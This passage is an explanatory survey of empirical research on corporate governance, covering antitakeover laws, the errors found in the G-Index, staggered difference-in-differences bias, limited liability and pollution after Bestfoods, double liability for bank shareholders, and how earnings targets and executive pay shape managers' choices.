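The best-known use of difference-in-differences in this field concerns business combination laws, which thirty states passed between 1985 and 1991 by Bertrand and Mullainathan's count. In the 1980s, corporate raiders often borrowed money to buy a company and repaid the loan by selling the company's assets. The new laws blocked such sales, along with mergers between the raider and the target, for three to five years unless the board had agreed in advance. This gave boards a near-veto over hostile takeovers. If fear of losing their jobs had kept managers focused on profit, they now had less reason to pursue it.

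Bertrand and Mullainathan examined about 224,000 yearly observations of American factories from 1976 to 1995. After a law passed, wages at the protected companies rose by about 1 per cent for production workers and about 4 per cent at head offices and similar sites. Companies normally closed or sold about 9 per cent of their plants each year and built or bought over 6 per cent, and both rates fell by about 2 percentage points. Companies did not grow overall, and their productivity and return on capital declined.

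The unsupervised managers seemed to prefer what Bertrand and Mullainathan call the quiet life to the empire-building many economists had expected. Closing a plant means layoffs and fights with unions, opening one is a lot of work, and better pay helps avoid conflict with workers. The result fits the earlier point that protecting managers from dismissal gives them freedom without making them care more about outsiders. Workers gained a little, but unlike outsiders, they have contracts and see their managers every day. The study didn't measure pollution or any other harm to outsiders.

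Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether the changes had begun before the laws. They found no early change in wages, but the result for plant openings was less clear. In the year before a law, the companies it would soon cover were opening or buying plants at a rate 1.7 points higher than expected. This reassured Bertrand and Mullainathan that the decline had not started early, but it also suggests that companies the laws covered and those they didn't were not following the same trend.

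Karpoff and Wittry (2018) raised a more serious challenge in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, arguing that researchers had misunderstood the legal history. Their 2015 draft, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, uses Massachusetts as an example. The state passed its business combination law in 1989, so a standard study treats companies there as exposed to takeovers before that year and protected afterwards. But Massachusetts already had a very strict antitakeover law from 1976 until 1982, when the US Supreme Court effectively struck down all laws of that type, and it passed a different kind in 1987. For much of the period before 1989, then, managers in Massachusetts were at least as safe from takeovers as they were later. About 90 per cent of the companies in a standard database that came under business combination laws had previously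 been protected by a law of the 1976 type.

Companies could also adopt their own takeover defences. Cullinane Database Systems, a Massachusetts firm, did so in 1982, so the 1989 law probably made little difference to it. Other companies asked for the laws. In July 1987 the oil company Mesa Petroleum announced that it planned to buy a $15 million stake in Boeing, and within two weeks Washington, where Boeing was based, passed a business combination law. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found it reassuring that a single company was often behind a law, since the state's other companies had not asked for it. That reasoning holds for the other companies, but for Boeing the law was no more an outside event than a poison pill it adopted itself. At least 158 companies later opted out of such laws. They could not have opted out of a court decision like *Bestfoods*, the US Supreme Court ruling on parent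 companies' liability for pollution, which supports a stronger research design.

In the draft, Karpoff and Wittry first reproduced the usual findings on how business combination laws affect seven financial outcomes, then added the missing legal history. The laws' effect was no longer statistically significant for four of the seven, including return on assets. Among companies with their own takeover defences, it was not significant for any of the seven. An earlier finding that the laws reduced patenting also disappeared, except among the few companies that had lobbied for the laws.

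Karpoff and Wittry found lower returns on assets and fewer patents at companies in states whose laws expressly allowed poison pills. *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* disputes this, reporting little evidence of any consistent effect with newer statistical methods. This may be because a board without a pill can adopt one when a bidder appears, so a law that permits pills may change little.

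Karpoff and Wittry re-tested financial measures and patents, so they did not overturn the findings on wages and plant closures. But those findings rely on the same laws and the same faulty "before" period. It is still plausible that some protected managers choose the quiet life, but the evidence is much weaker than it looked in 2003.

### An index full of errors

Another line of research scored companies on their rules. In 2003 the economists Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick published a governance index, or G-Index, which counts the provisions that protect managers from shareholders. It converts 28 provisions into 24 yes-or-no items (Larcker, Reiss and Xiao, 2017, *Corporate Governance Data and Measures Revisited*). Companies that gave shareholders more rights had higher investment returns. Scholars cited the index thousands of times, according to the University of Virginia School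 of Law.

The index had two obvious weaknesses from the start. It gives every provision the same weight, so two trivial ones count for more than one powerful defence. Companies also choose most of these provisions themselves, which brings back the selection problem.

In *Cleaning Corporate Governance*, Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues (2021) later collected three decades of charters from thousands of listed companies and found an error rate of more than 80 per cent in the G-Index. The index has 24 parts, so even if a coder were right about each one 93 per cent of the time, more than four-fifths of companies would have at least one mistake in their score.

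Correcting the errors substantially weakened the link between shareholder rights and returns. This is a little surprising, because random errors usually obscure a real relationship, so correcting them should make it clearer. Either the errors were not random or the original result was partly due to chance. Applying better statistics to the same database would not have revealed the problem.

### Problems with timing and reuse

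Difference-in-differences can also give wrong results when states pass a law in different years, even if the data are perfect. Suppose a law raises wages by 1 per cent in its first year and by a total of 3 per cent by the end of its second. State A passes it in 2001 and state B in 2002. During 2002, the law raises wages by 1 per cent in B and by another 2 per cent in A, where its effect is still growing. A researcher who uses A as the comparison for B will calculate an effect of 1 − 2 = −1 per cent and conclude that the law cuts wages, although it raised them in both states.

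The standard method mixes comparisons like this one with sound ones. Baker, Larcker and Wang (2022) show in *How much should we trust staggered difference-in-differences estimates?* that the method is reliable if every affected company gets the law at once, or if the effect is the same for all companies and doesn't change over time. When timing and effects both vary, the estimate is likely to be biased. They re-examined published results with methods that avoid the bad comparisons, and many of the answers differed substantially. The antitakeover studies are vulnerable to this problem. Bertrand and Mullainathan's wage effect grew from 0.9 per cent in the year of the law to 1.9 per cent two years later, and their comparison group included companies whose states had already passed a law. The bias probably made their estimate of the wage effect too small.

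Researchers also often reuse the same event. Karpoff and Wittry counted more than 40 further papers that used antitakeover laws to study outcomes ranging from cash holdings to innovation. Suppose the laws had no effect on anything, and researchers tested 40 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent threshold. On average, two tests would show a "significant" effect by chance, and the probability that at least one would is 87 per cent. If journals prefer positive results, readers will mostly see these false positives.

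Random assignment doesn't prevent false positives when many studies reuse the same experiment. In a programme called Regulation SHO, the US securities regulator temporarily lifted limits on short selling, which means betting that a share price will fall, for a randomly chosen set of stocks. Marginal Revolution's *The Danger of Reusing Natural Experiments* (2019) reports that more than fifty studies had used the programme to test a variety of hypotheses. *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2023) applied stricter standards, which allow for the number of tests, to published results from this programme and from the business combination laws. Many of the results from both were no longer significant.

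### Questions to ask of any study

- Who chose the structure, and would they have behaved differently under another one?
- What else changed at the same time, such as the managers, the debt or the local economy?
- Were the two groups of companies moving in step before the event?
- Did the event really change anyone's power, or did companies already have the same protection from another source?
- Which companies are missing because they failed or never had to report?
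- Has anyone checked the data against the original documents?
- How many other outcomes have researchers tested with the same event?
- Did the study measure harm to outsiders, or only profits, wages and share prices?
- Are there enough companies to compare? For AI developers, there are probably too few for any of these three designs.

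## Does limited liability make firms take more risks at other people's expense?

Limited liability probably does make firms take more risks at other people's expense, at least when they could cause more damage than they can pay for. Its effects are easier to study than those of most features of a company, because courts and legislatures have sometimes changed it for some firms and not for others. Research on factories, banks and oil wells has mostly found that it increases such risk-taking, although economists dispute the size of the effect and some studies of banks found the opposite.

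### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a chemical storage company has $100 million in assets. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a tank will leak and do $1 billion of damage to the neighbours. A second wall around the tanks would cost $5 million a year and cut that chance to 0.2 per cent. A court would order the company to pay for all the damage, but the company can't pay more than it owns, and limited liability means its shareholders don't owe the rest.

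| $ million a year | Without the wall | With the wall | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Expected payment by a company with $100 million | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected payment by a company with $1,000 million | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The wall is worth building because it costs $5 million and prevents $8 million of expected damage. But it saves the owners only $0.8 million, so they don't build it. The company behaves as though s, the weight on outside harm, were 0.1. The owners would build the wall if the company had more than $625 million, so the threat of a lawsuit can lead a company to take precautions even if it could not pay for the whole disaster.

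The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this situation also draws people into activities that aren't worth the risk and discourages them from buying insurance. Suppose the storage business earns $4 million a year before any spending on accidents or walls, and its owners expect to keep $3 million of that. Even with the wall, the business costs society $7 million a year in precautions and remaining damage, so it would be better if nobody ran it. Full insurance without the wall would cost about $10 million, ten times what the owners expect to pay uninsured, so they won't buy it voluntarily. If the law made them buy it and the insurer inspected the tanks, building the wall would cut the premium to about $2 million. A more profitable company would then build the wall, and this one would close.

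A person with no savings is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. Limited liability lets rich owners avoid paying too, by operating through a company with too few assets to cover the harm it causes. For example, a parent company worth billions can put its storage tanks into a subsidiary with $100 million in assets, and victims of a leak can then collect no more than that. Even a very rich company couldn't pay for a large enough disaster, which is one reason the problem may matter for AI developers.

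### Should shareholders pay the rest?

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel gave the standard defence of limited liability in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985). If any shareholder could owe all of a company's debts, victims would sue the richest ones, so each investor would need to know how rich the others were. The same share would be worth less to a millionaire than to a student, which would make it hard to trade shares at a single market price. An investor who spread their savings across a hundred companies could lose their house if any one of them couldn't pay its debts.

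These arguments are much weaker when the shareholder is another company, because a parent that owns all of a subsidiary already watches it closely and has no fellow shareholders to worry about. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) points out that Easterbrook and Fischel recognised this and used it to explain why courts are more willing to make parent companies pay than to make individual investors pay.

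In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders should pay whatever a company cannot pay to the people it injures, each in proportion to their stake. Lenders and suppliers, who can negotiate, would still have no claim on shareholders. If the storage company's tanks leaked, its shareholders would owe the $900 million shortfall, and someone with $1,000 of shares would owe $9,000, however rich or poor the other shareholders were. The share price would therefore fall by roughly the expected damage, and managers who cared about it would build the wall.

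The law professor Janet Cooper Alexander replied that a court in the state where the tanks leaked might have no power over shareholders who lived elsewhere. Another law professor, Joseph Grundfest, argued that shares in dangerous companies would end up with investors whom courts could not reach, such as people abroad or funds with few assets. These investors would pay more for the shares because they didn't expect to pay damages, so the price would barely reflect the risk. Hansmann and Kraakman answered that such evasion would be costly and incomplete.

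Easterbrook and Fischel's worries about other shareholders' wealth mostly don't apply to a proportional rule. Shares in American Express traded with unlimited liability until 1965, so unlimited liability doesn't always prevent public trading. Grundfest's objection that the most dangerous companies would attract the owners least able to pay is harder to answer. Making only parent companies liable would avoid much of this difficulty, since a parent is usually a single defendant that a court can find.

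### Parents, subsidiaries and toxic waste

In 1980, after toxic chemicals seeped out of an old landfill at Love Canal in New York State, Congress passed the Superfund law, which makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, even after the sites have closed. A cleanup costs $43 million on average and sometimes far more. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, which filed for bankruptcy, and recovered only a fraction of that amount.

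If a subsidiary could not pay, the EPA could try to make its parent pay as an "operator" of the site. The federal appeals courts, each covering a group of states called a circuit, disagreed about when a parent was liable, so the outcome depended on where the plant was. In three circuits, a parent was liable if it had the power to control the subsidiary, while four others required that it had actually exercised control. In the remaining circuits, a parent was liable only if it had abused the subsidiary's separate legal status, for instance to commit fraud.

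In *United States v. Bestfoods* (June 1998), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the two broader tests. Since then, a parent company counts as an operator only if it runs the polluting plant itself. Choosing the subsidiary's directors or approving its budget is not enough. The ruling gave parent companies new protection in seven circuits and changed little in the rest.

Akey and Appel used this legal change as a natural experiment. They followed 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each and about four toxic chemicals per plant. Just over half of the plants were in the seven circuits where the law changed. Their main calculations compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. They looked mainly at waste that went into the ground, because that is what Superfund cleans up.

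After the ruling, ground pollution rose by 5–9 per cent at the affected plants relative to the others. The affected plants also made fewer changes to their production process to prevent waste, such as improving equipment. Akey and Appel give this fall as 15–17 per cent in their introduction, but their detailed results imply 16–35 per cent. They detected no change in output or employment, so the plants apparently polluted more because they took less care, not because they produced more. Similarly, the wall in the storage example costs the same however many chemicals the company stores.

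Local events, such as a regional boom, could also have raised pollution in the seven circuits. But plants without a parent company, which gained no protection, did not increase their ground pollution. Air and water pollution didn't clearly change either, and the result held when Akey and Appel left out any one circuit.

The increase occurred only at subsidiaries with below-average credit scores. This fits the theory, because a parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary can't pay its own bills. The ruling may also have weakened subsidiaries financially. The share with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, or 23 per cent of the average, perhaps because parents left less money in them. Shares in parents with many plants in the affected circuits gained about 1 per cent around the Supreme Court hearing but did not react to the ruling itself.

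### How much more pollution?

Akey and Appel's estimate of 5–9 per cent is an increase relative to the average logarithm of plants' emissions, so it doesn't mean that plants buried 5–9 per cent more pounds of waste. They added one pound to each plant's emissions before taking the logarithm, because zero has no logarithm and nearly 85 per cent of their observations showed no ground pollution.

On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 10 pounds to 20 counts about as much as a rise from 100,000 to 200,000. If one plant's pollution rises from 10 pounds to 20 and another's falls from 100,000 to 80,000, the average logarithm rises even though total pollution falls by a fifth.

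Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, argue that researchers should use Poisson regression for such data, because it models the average number of pounds directly. When they reran one of Akey and Appel's calculations on the original data with Poisson regression, the estimated effect changed from +0.047 (standard error 0.014) to −0.050 (standard error 0.138). The new estimate is compatible with anything from a 27 per cent fall in pollution to a 25 per cent rise. This shows that the original finding depends on the method, though it doesn't refute it.

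Poisson regression can also be far from the best choice when data contain many zeros and vary much more for some observations than for others, as Capponi and Qu (2025) show in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*. The best method differed between their datasets, which covered loan defaults, credit ratings, patents and property investment. Data on ground pollution contain many zeros too, so a third method might produce yet another result.

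The result on prevention is more robust because it depends only on whether a plant took a step to reduce waste, so the dispute about logarithms doesn't affect it. In the year before the ruling, plants in the seven circuits took such steps for 7.7 per cent of their chemicals, against 6.1 per cent elsewhere. The later fall was about as large as this gap, as one would expect if the threat of liability had caused the gap. The ruling probably led some companies to take less care, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much extra waste resulted.

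### Banks that could send shareholders a bill

*Bestfoods* concerned parent companies, but American banking history offers a test with ordinary shareholders. Until 1933, investors in most American banks had double liability. If a bank failed, someone who held a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and owe depositors and other creditors up to another $100. Some states, however, gave shareholders in the banks they regulated limited liability, also known as single liability.

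Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Distress was 29 per cent more common among banks with single liability, where distress includes closing permanently or temporarily, selling out to another bank, and raising emergency capital. They were 20 per cent more likely to close permanently and 69 per cent more likely to sell out.

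Aldunate and colleagues checked whether the states with single liability simply had worse economies by looking at nationally regulated banks, whose shareholders had double liability everywhere. Allowing for how these banks fared in each state did not change the conclusion. The extra money from double liability arrives only after a bank has failed, so it cannot itself keep the bank open. If banks with double liability failed less often, it must be because somebody behaved differently.

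Earlier research gave mixed results, as Aldunate and colleagues acknowledge. Grossman (2001) compared states from 1892 to 1930 and found that those with single liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer during banking crises. Calomiris and Wilson (2004) studied about 40 listed New York City banks and found that those with limited liability had less volatile assets between 1929 and 1933. Aldunate and colleagues follow thousands of individual banks and match them by region and size, which is not possible when comparing whole states.

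In theory, though, double liability could have led banks to take more risk overall. Before deposit insurance, the threat that depositors would withdraw their savings from a reckless bank gave bankers a reason to be careful. Double liability made deposits safer, so depositors had less reason to pay attention.

In a 2018 working paper that they summarised for the Cato Institute, Anderson, Barth and Choi tested this idea by comparing banks in New York, which had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, which had single liability. Before the Depression, the two groups held similar shares of their assets in cash and had similar ratios of equity to assets, with no significant differences. During the Depression, single-liability banks lost an extra 2.75 percentage points of deposits every six months. They also paid higher interest, as one would expect if savers wanted compensation for the extra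 risk. Anderson, Barth and Choi concluded that double liability had failed to make banks more prudent because it weakened discipline by depositors.

Aldunate and colleagues also found that single-liability banks lost more deposits, but they explain it differently. They think depositors left because the banks were in worse health, since these banks also failed more often. They add that researchers can measure withdrawals only at banks that survived. They found no difference in cash or borrowing before the Depression either, and suggest that single-liability banks may have made riskier loans or gambled once they started losing money.

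Failure rates are better evidence than cash ratios, because a bank can hold plenty of cash and still make bad loans. If weaker discipline by depositors had cancelled the benefit of double liability, the two groups should have failed about equally often. But the failure rates don't prove that shareholders or managers became more careful. Depositors may have run from some healthy banks just because the shareholders would owe them nothing if the bank failed, and the runs could have caused the failures. Double liability would then have made banks safer mainly by preventing runs.

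Lawmakers abolished double liability soon after 1933 anyway. Many shareholders who had played no part in running a failed bank resented being billed during the Depression, and the new deposit insurance seemed to offer enough protection. Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal would probably meet the same resistance after a large disaster.

### Making someone else care

A government can keep limited liability and still make sure victims can be compensated. In 2001 Texas required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage they could not pay for themselves, a requirement often called bonding. Insurers set the price based on each driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

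Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small drillers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often after the requirement began, while large drillers' violations showed no meaningful change. Part of the improvement came from small firms with the worst environmental records leaving the market. Many small firms also cut production. Most of the lost output moved to larger firms with better records, and some expensive production ended. Boomhower suggests that this production, like the $4 million storage business, may have cost society more than it was worth.

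Large drillers are a useful comparison because they faced the same oil prices and inspectors as the small ones. They could already pay for most of the damage they might cause, so the requirement gave them little new reason to be careful. The difference in how large and small drillers responded is therefore good evidence that small firms had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid costs.

The requirement did not solve the problem of abandoned wells. Companies should seal a well when it stops producing, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. The United States has an estimated 2.1 million unsealed abandoned wells. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, reports that the bill for Texas wells without a responsible owner has reached a record $202 million, partly because there are more of these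 wells and they are deeper.

Companies can also sell a well before they have to pay to seal it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells are sold especially often and tend to go to low-revenue firms. After a sale, the wells produce about as much as similar ones but are less likely to be sealed. Some sellers may be choosing wells that would be unusually expensive to seal. Still, if buyers were simply better at running old wells, one might expect them to produce more oil. A small buyer has less to lose in bankruptcy, so the well can be worth more to it than to a large company that would have to pay to seal it.

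Lenders can also put pressure on a company if its pollution could reduce how much they are repaid. A company that reorganises in bankruptcy can normally cancel many of its debts, including some cleanup costs. But in the *Apex Oil* case, a federal court ruled in 2008 that certain cleanup duties survive bankruptcy, and an appeals court agreed in 2009. Suppose a bankrupt company is worth $60 million, owes lenders $50 million and faces a $40 million cleanup. The lenders get about $33 million if the money is split between them and the cleanup in proportion to those amounts, but $20 million if the company must pay for the cleanup first.

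*Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, credits the law professor Michael Ohlrogge with documenting how the ruling put cleanups ahead of creditors. It explains that lenders who expect this have a reason to press a struggling company to pollute less. Ohlrogge used the ruling as a natural experiment in *Bankruptcy claim dischargeability and public externalities*, according to *Public Externality* (2025) in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous.

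*Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* examined financially stressed companies across the country that had cleanup duties of this kind. After the ruling, their bond and share prices fell and their borrowing costs rose. They then did more to prevent pollution and emitted less of the chemicals in question.

The size of this effect is doubtful. Toxic releases fell by an estimated 19.48 per cent among heavy polluters close to bankruptcy, which the finance professor Laura Starks thought very large when she discussed the research. The ruling came during a deep recession and shortly before a government campaign against hazardous waste, which would have affected heavy polluters more than others. The higher borrowing costs suggest that lenders noticed the ruling, but some of the fall in pollution probably had other causes.

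### Where the effect is strong and where it is weak

In the more convincing studies, weak subsidiaries polluted more after *Bestfoods* and small Texas drillers changed their behavior when the state required insurance, while solvent subsidiaries and large drillers did not respond. Because the two studies used different laws, industries and methods, their agreement is better evidence for the judgment-proof problem than the percentage either study reports. It also implies that limited liability matters little for most of the harm that large, financially healthy companies do, since they can pay for it.

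Such companies may still do great damage. DuPont emitted the toxic chemical PFOA for six decades. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses the case to examine how lawsuits, regulation and concern for reputation can all fail at once. Making shareholders pay a company's unpaid damages has no effect if victims never win a judgment against the company.

The percentages don't transfer well to other settings. The factories in Akey and Appel's study also had to follow separate waste-handling rules, which limited how much they could respond to weaker liability, so the effect might be larger in an industry with few such rules. These studies also provide little evidence about very rare disasters. In theory, the problem is worst for these disasters because the damage far exceeds the company's assets. But managers who ignore a one-in-a-thousand risk may go on ignoring it even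 if their company would have to pay for all the damage.

The effect of limited liability on risk-taking also depends a lot on whether the people who run the company would share the loss. Bank managers in the 1920s usually owned large stakes in their banks, and Aldunate suspects that double liability worked mainly by exposing them to more of the risk. Scattered shareholders with a few hundred dollars in each company might have had less influence. In Akey and Appel's study, pollution rose after *Bestfoods* at companies whose executives' pay increased most when the share price became more volatile, and showed no clear rise at the others. Executives who gain from volatility and don't pay for cleanups have little reason to spend company money on preventing pollution. That may explain the difference, but the two groups of companies also differed in other ways.

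## Does pressure to raise shareholder value change what managers do?

Pressure to raise shareholder value seems to change what managers do, although most of the measured changes are modest. Companies that only just reach an earnings target tend to have more injuries and release more toxic chemicals. Wages tend to fall after a chief executive with a business degree takes over. Much of this research compares companies that may have differed anyway, so it is harder to say how much of the change the pressure itself caused.

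Shareholders seldom tell managers what to do, so they influence most decisions indirectly. One way is through share-based pay, which makes an executive richer when the share price rises. An executive who is about to sell should therefore favour whatever raises the price soon, while one who has to hold the shares for ten years should care about profits in ten years.

Quarterly earnings targets also put pressure on managers through the share price. Analysts publish forecasts of a company's earnings per share, and the price can drop sharply if the company falls short. If managers respond to this pressure, they are likely to cut corners mainly when the company is close to the forecast, because that is when doing so can determine whether the company meets it.

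Activist funds buy a stake in a company and campaign for changes, often threatening to replace directors. They should have the largest effect at wasteful companies, though they might cut useful spending too. Finally, managers' training may shape what they think their job is. If so, managers taught that they work for shareholders should behave differently from other managers, even with the same pay and targets.

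### Missing by a cent

eBay's earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent a share below the forecast, and its share price fell by 22 per cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). The finance chiefs whom Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, interviewed had an explanation for such reactions. Investors assume that any well-run company can find an extra cent somewhere, so a company that doesn't find it probably has worse problems. One of them compared a missed target to a cockroach, which makes people assume there are hundreds more behind the walls.

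Graham and colleagues surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them at listed companies. About 80 per cent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to reach an earnings target, and 55 per cent would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 8 per cent would change accounting assumptions, perhaps because auditors can challenge those but can't easily challenge a decision to postpone repairs.

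One question described a project that would return 16 per cent at a company whose capital cost 12 per cent. The project was worth doing, but it would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 per cent when the company would still hit the earnings forecast, and at 59 per cent when the project would make it miss. The chance was lower still, at 52 per cent, when the company was already 50 cents below the forecast and could not reach it. So the executives disliked reporting lower earnings in general, not only when the project would make the company miss a target.

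Only about a tenth of the executives who received the survey answered it, and they may not act as they said they would. Graham and colleagues argue that the true figures could be higher, because executives have little reason to exaggerate their own bad decisions.

The survey also shows that pressure to meet earnings targets differs from shareholder primacy. An executive who rejects a project worth more than it costs makes shareholders poorer in the long run. More than three-quarters of the executives said that meeting targets helped the management team's reputation, and one said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Giving up shareholder value to protect one's job or reputation is an agency cost in Jensen and Meckling's sense. However, many executives thought this was also the lesser evil for shareholders, because the market reacts so badly to a missed target.

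### Injuries and toxic releases

The accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel looked for the effects of this pressure in workplace injury records. Their data covered 868 American companies and more than 35,000 yearly site reports from 2002 to 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. They singled out companies that met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because these companies are the most likely to have strained to meet it. The median site at these companies had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at other companies. In their summary for CLS Blue Sky Blog, Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12 per cent.

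Companies that only just met their earnings forecasts had the largest share of sites with high injury rates. If injuries and earnings rose together only because factories were busy, companies that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had the largest share. Among companies that just met the forecast, injuries were higher where discretionary spending had fallen and where each employee was producing more, which suggests less training and supervision and a faster pace of work.

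The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries add more to a company's insurance costs, and at companies that depend on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In terms of the model at the start, managers at these companies may not value workers' safety more than other managers do, but they have to pay for more of the harm.

People outside the company may suffer too. A study described in UCLA Anderson Review followed 559 American companies between 1994 and 2018 and found that a company's toxic releases were about 15 per cent higher in years when it met or just beat its forecasts than in its other years. There was no such increase when companies beat the forecast by more than two cents or missed it badly.

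Many pollution controls cost money to run, so a plant can save quickly by using them less. For instance, a factory can turn off a wet scrubber, which removes toxic gas from its exhaust, in one quarter and turn it back on in the next. The extra pollution went into the air, not into water or the ground. The study found no increase for ozone and lead, which the government monitors in real time, so managers may have kept up the controls on those because they could be caught quickly.

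Companies with better environmental ratings polluted less on average but increased their pollution more in the years when they narrowly met a forecast. A good record may have let them pollute more without attracting a regulator's attention. If so, the ratings were a poor guide to what those companies would do under pressure.

The 15 per cent figure comes from an analysis of logarithms, so it has some of the same problems as the estimates for *Bestfoods* in the previous section, though the researchers also found an increase when they divided releases by revenue. Companies were also not randomly assigned to just meet their forecasts. The pattern is quite specific, which makes a coincidence less likely, but managers who are good at hitting targets may also be careless about other things.

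This behaviour does not require private shareholders. In China, Liu and colleagues found that state-owned enterprises under earnings pressure reported higher emissions of toxic gas, but only if they were under the central government. Private Chinese companies showed no such increase. Liu and colleagues suggest that the central government shielded its own companies from local environmental officials. Weak enforcement may therefore matter as much as who is seeking the profit.

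### When the chief executive's shares vest

Researchers can't learn much about share-based pay by comparing executives who own many shares with those who own few. Boards choose pay packages to suit the company, and an executive who expects bad news may both sell shares and cut investment. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) avoids much of this problem by looking at when shares vest, or become free for the executive to sell. The vesting date usually depends on a grant made several years earlier, so it has little to do with the company's prospects in the quarter when the shares vest.

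The study's sample had 26,724 quarterly observations of chief executives from 2006 to 2010. Shares and options worth $785,000 vested in the average quarter. When the vesting amount was one standard deviation higher, the growth of spending on research, buildings and equipment fell by an annualised 0.2 per cent of the company's assets. This is about $1.8 million a year for the median company, or 11 per cent of the average investment rate. In the same quarters, companies were more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance, and chief executives tended to sell shares just after the guidance.

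Edmans and colleagues present evidence against two explanations in which the cuts do no damage. The first is that boards timed the vesting for quarters when they expected fewer good projects. They would have had to predict a particular quarter several years ahead, and the result held when the analysis included only grants at least two years old. The second is that executives usually spend too much and the approaching sale makes them stop. One would then expect them to trim other costs as well, but the study found no sign of this. The effect was also generally weaker at companies with more large shareholders, who have a reason to look beyond the latest earnings.

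So pay contracts probably change real decisions. Whether these decisions destroy value is less clear, because researchers can see that a company cut a project but not what the project would have earned. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019) raises the same problem about research on executive incentives in general.

The study implies that when executives can sell their shares matters as well as how many they have. Edmans and colleagues cite work by Flammer and Bansal, who used regression discontinuity to study shareholder votes on tying executives' pay to longer periods. Companies where such proposals passed did better in the long run. Tying pay to longer periods would help patient shareholders, but it would protect people outside the company only from harm that eventually costs the company money.

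### Managers who went to business school

*Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) studies what happens when a chief executive with a business degree replaces one without. It compares companies that made this switch with companies that did not, using records for about 9,900 listed American companies and for listed and unlisted companies in Denmark.

| Change within five years of the appointment | United States | Denmark |
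|---|---|---|
| Workers' pay | −6% | −3% |
| Labour share (workers' part of the income the company generates) | −5 percentage points | −3 percentage points |
| Return on assets | +1.6 percentage points | +1.5 percentage points |
| Output, investment and employment | no detectable change | no detectable change |

The companies did not become more productive, so most of the extra profit seems to have come at workers' expense. More employees also left, especially better-paid ones.

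Danish exporters provided a more detailed test. Sometimes a country that buys a company's product starts importing more of it for reasons unrelated to the company. When this raised the value each worker produced by 10 per cent, managers without business degrees raised wages by 1.7 per cent, while managers with business degrees did not raise them. The two groups behaved similarly when exports fell, perhaps because any manager finds it hard to cut wages.

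A board might hire a business graduate because it already wants to cut labour costs, so wages would have fallen anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the previous chief executive had retired or died, and found similar effects. This makes the timing of the change closer to accidental, but the board still picks the successor. They also used the fact that boards with more MBA graduates are more likely to appoint one as chief executive. This method works only if those directors affect wages solely through whom they appoint, and not, for example, by pressing the new chief executive to hold down pay.

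The effect of business training is also hard to separate from the traits of the people who choose it. In a 2022 version, Acemoglu and colleagues used the influence of role models on Danish students' choice of subject, and concluded that business education itself caused the difference. The 2025 version leaves most of this question to a companion paper, but it reports that Danish managers with only economics degrees had no similar effect. This counts against the idea that anyone interested in money would behave this way.

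Even if business education is responsible, we don't know which part of it is. Business schools taught both that managers should serve shareholders and that a good company is lean. Chief executives with business degrees emphasized both ideas more in their annual reports than their predecessors had. A manager could cut pay out of loyalty to shareholders or because good managers are supposed to cut costs.

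### Permission to care about others

If a duty to shareholders makes managers neglect other people, loosening it should help those people. The constituency statutes described earlier, which let directors consider employees and communities, offer a test. *Impact of stakeholder orientation on innovation* (Flammer and Kacperczyk, 2016) uses difference-in-differences to compare companies in states that adopted a statute with companies elsewhere. Companies under the statutes obtained more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. MIT News reports that citations per patent rose by at least 6.3 per cent, and suggests that people took more risks with new ideas. *Stakeholder orientation and product market performance* uses a similar design and reports that the statutes raised sales growth by 1.7 per cent, with a larger effect at companies that rely heavily on labour.

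The research on company sales under such statutes is much less encouraging. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita found that directors obtained good prices for shareholders, and often payments or jobs for executives, but almost nothing for employees or communities.

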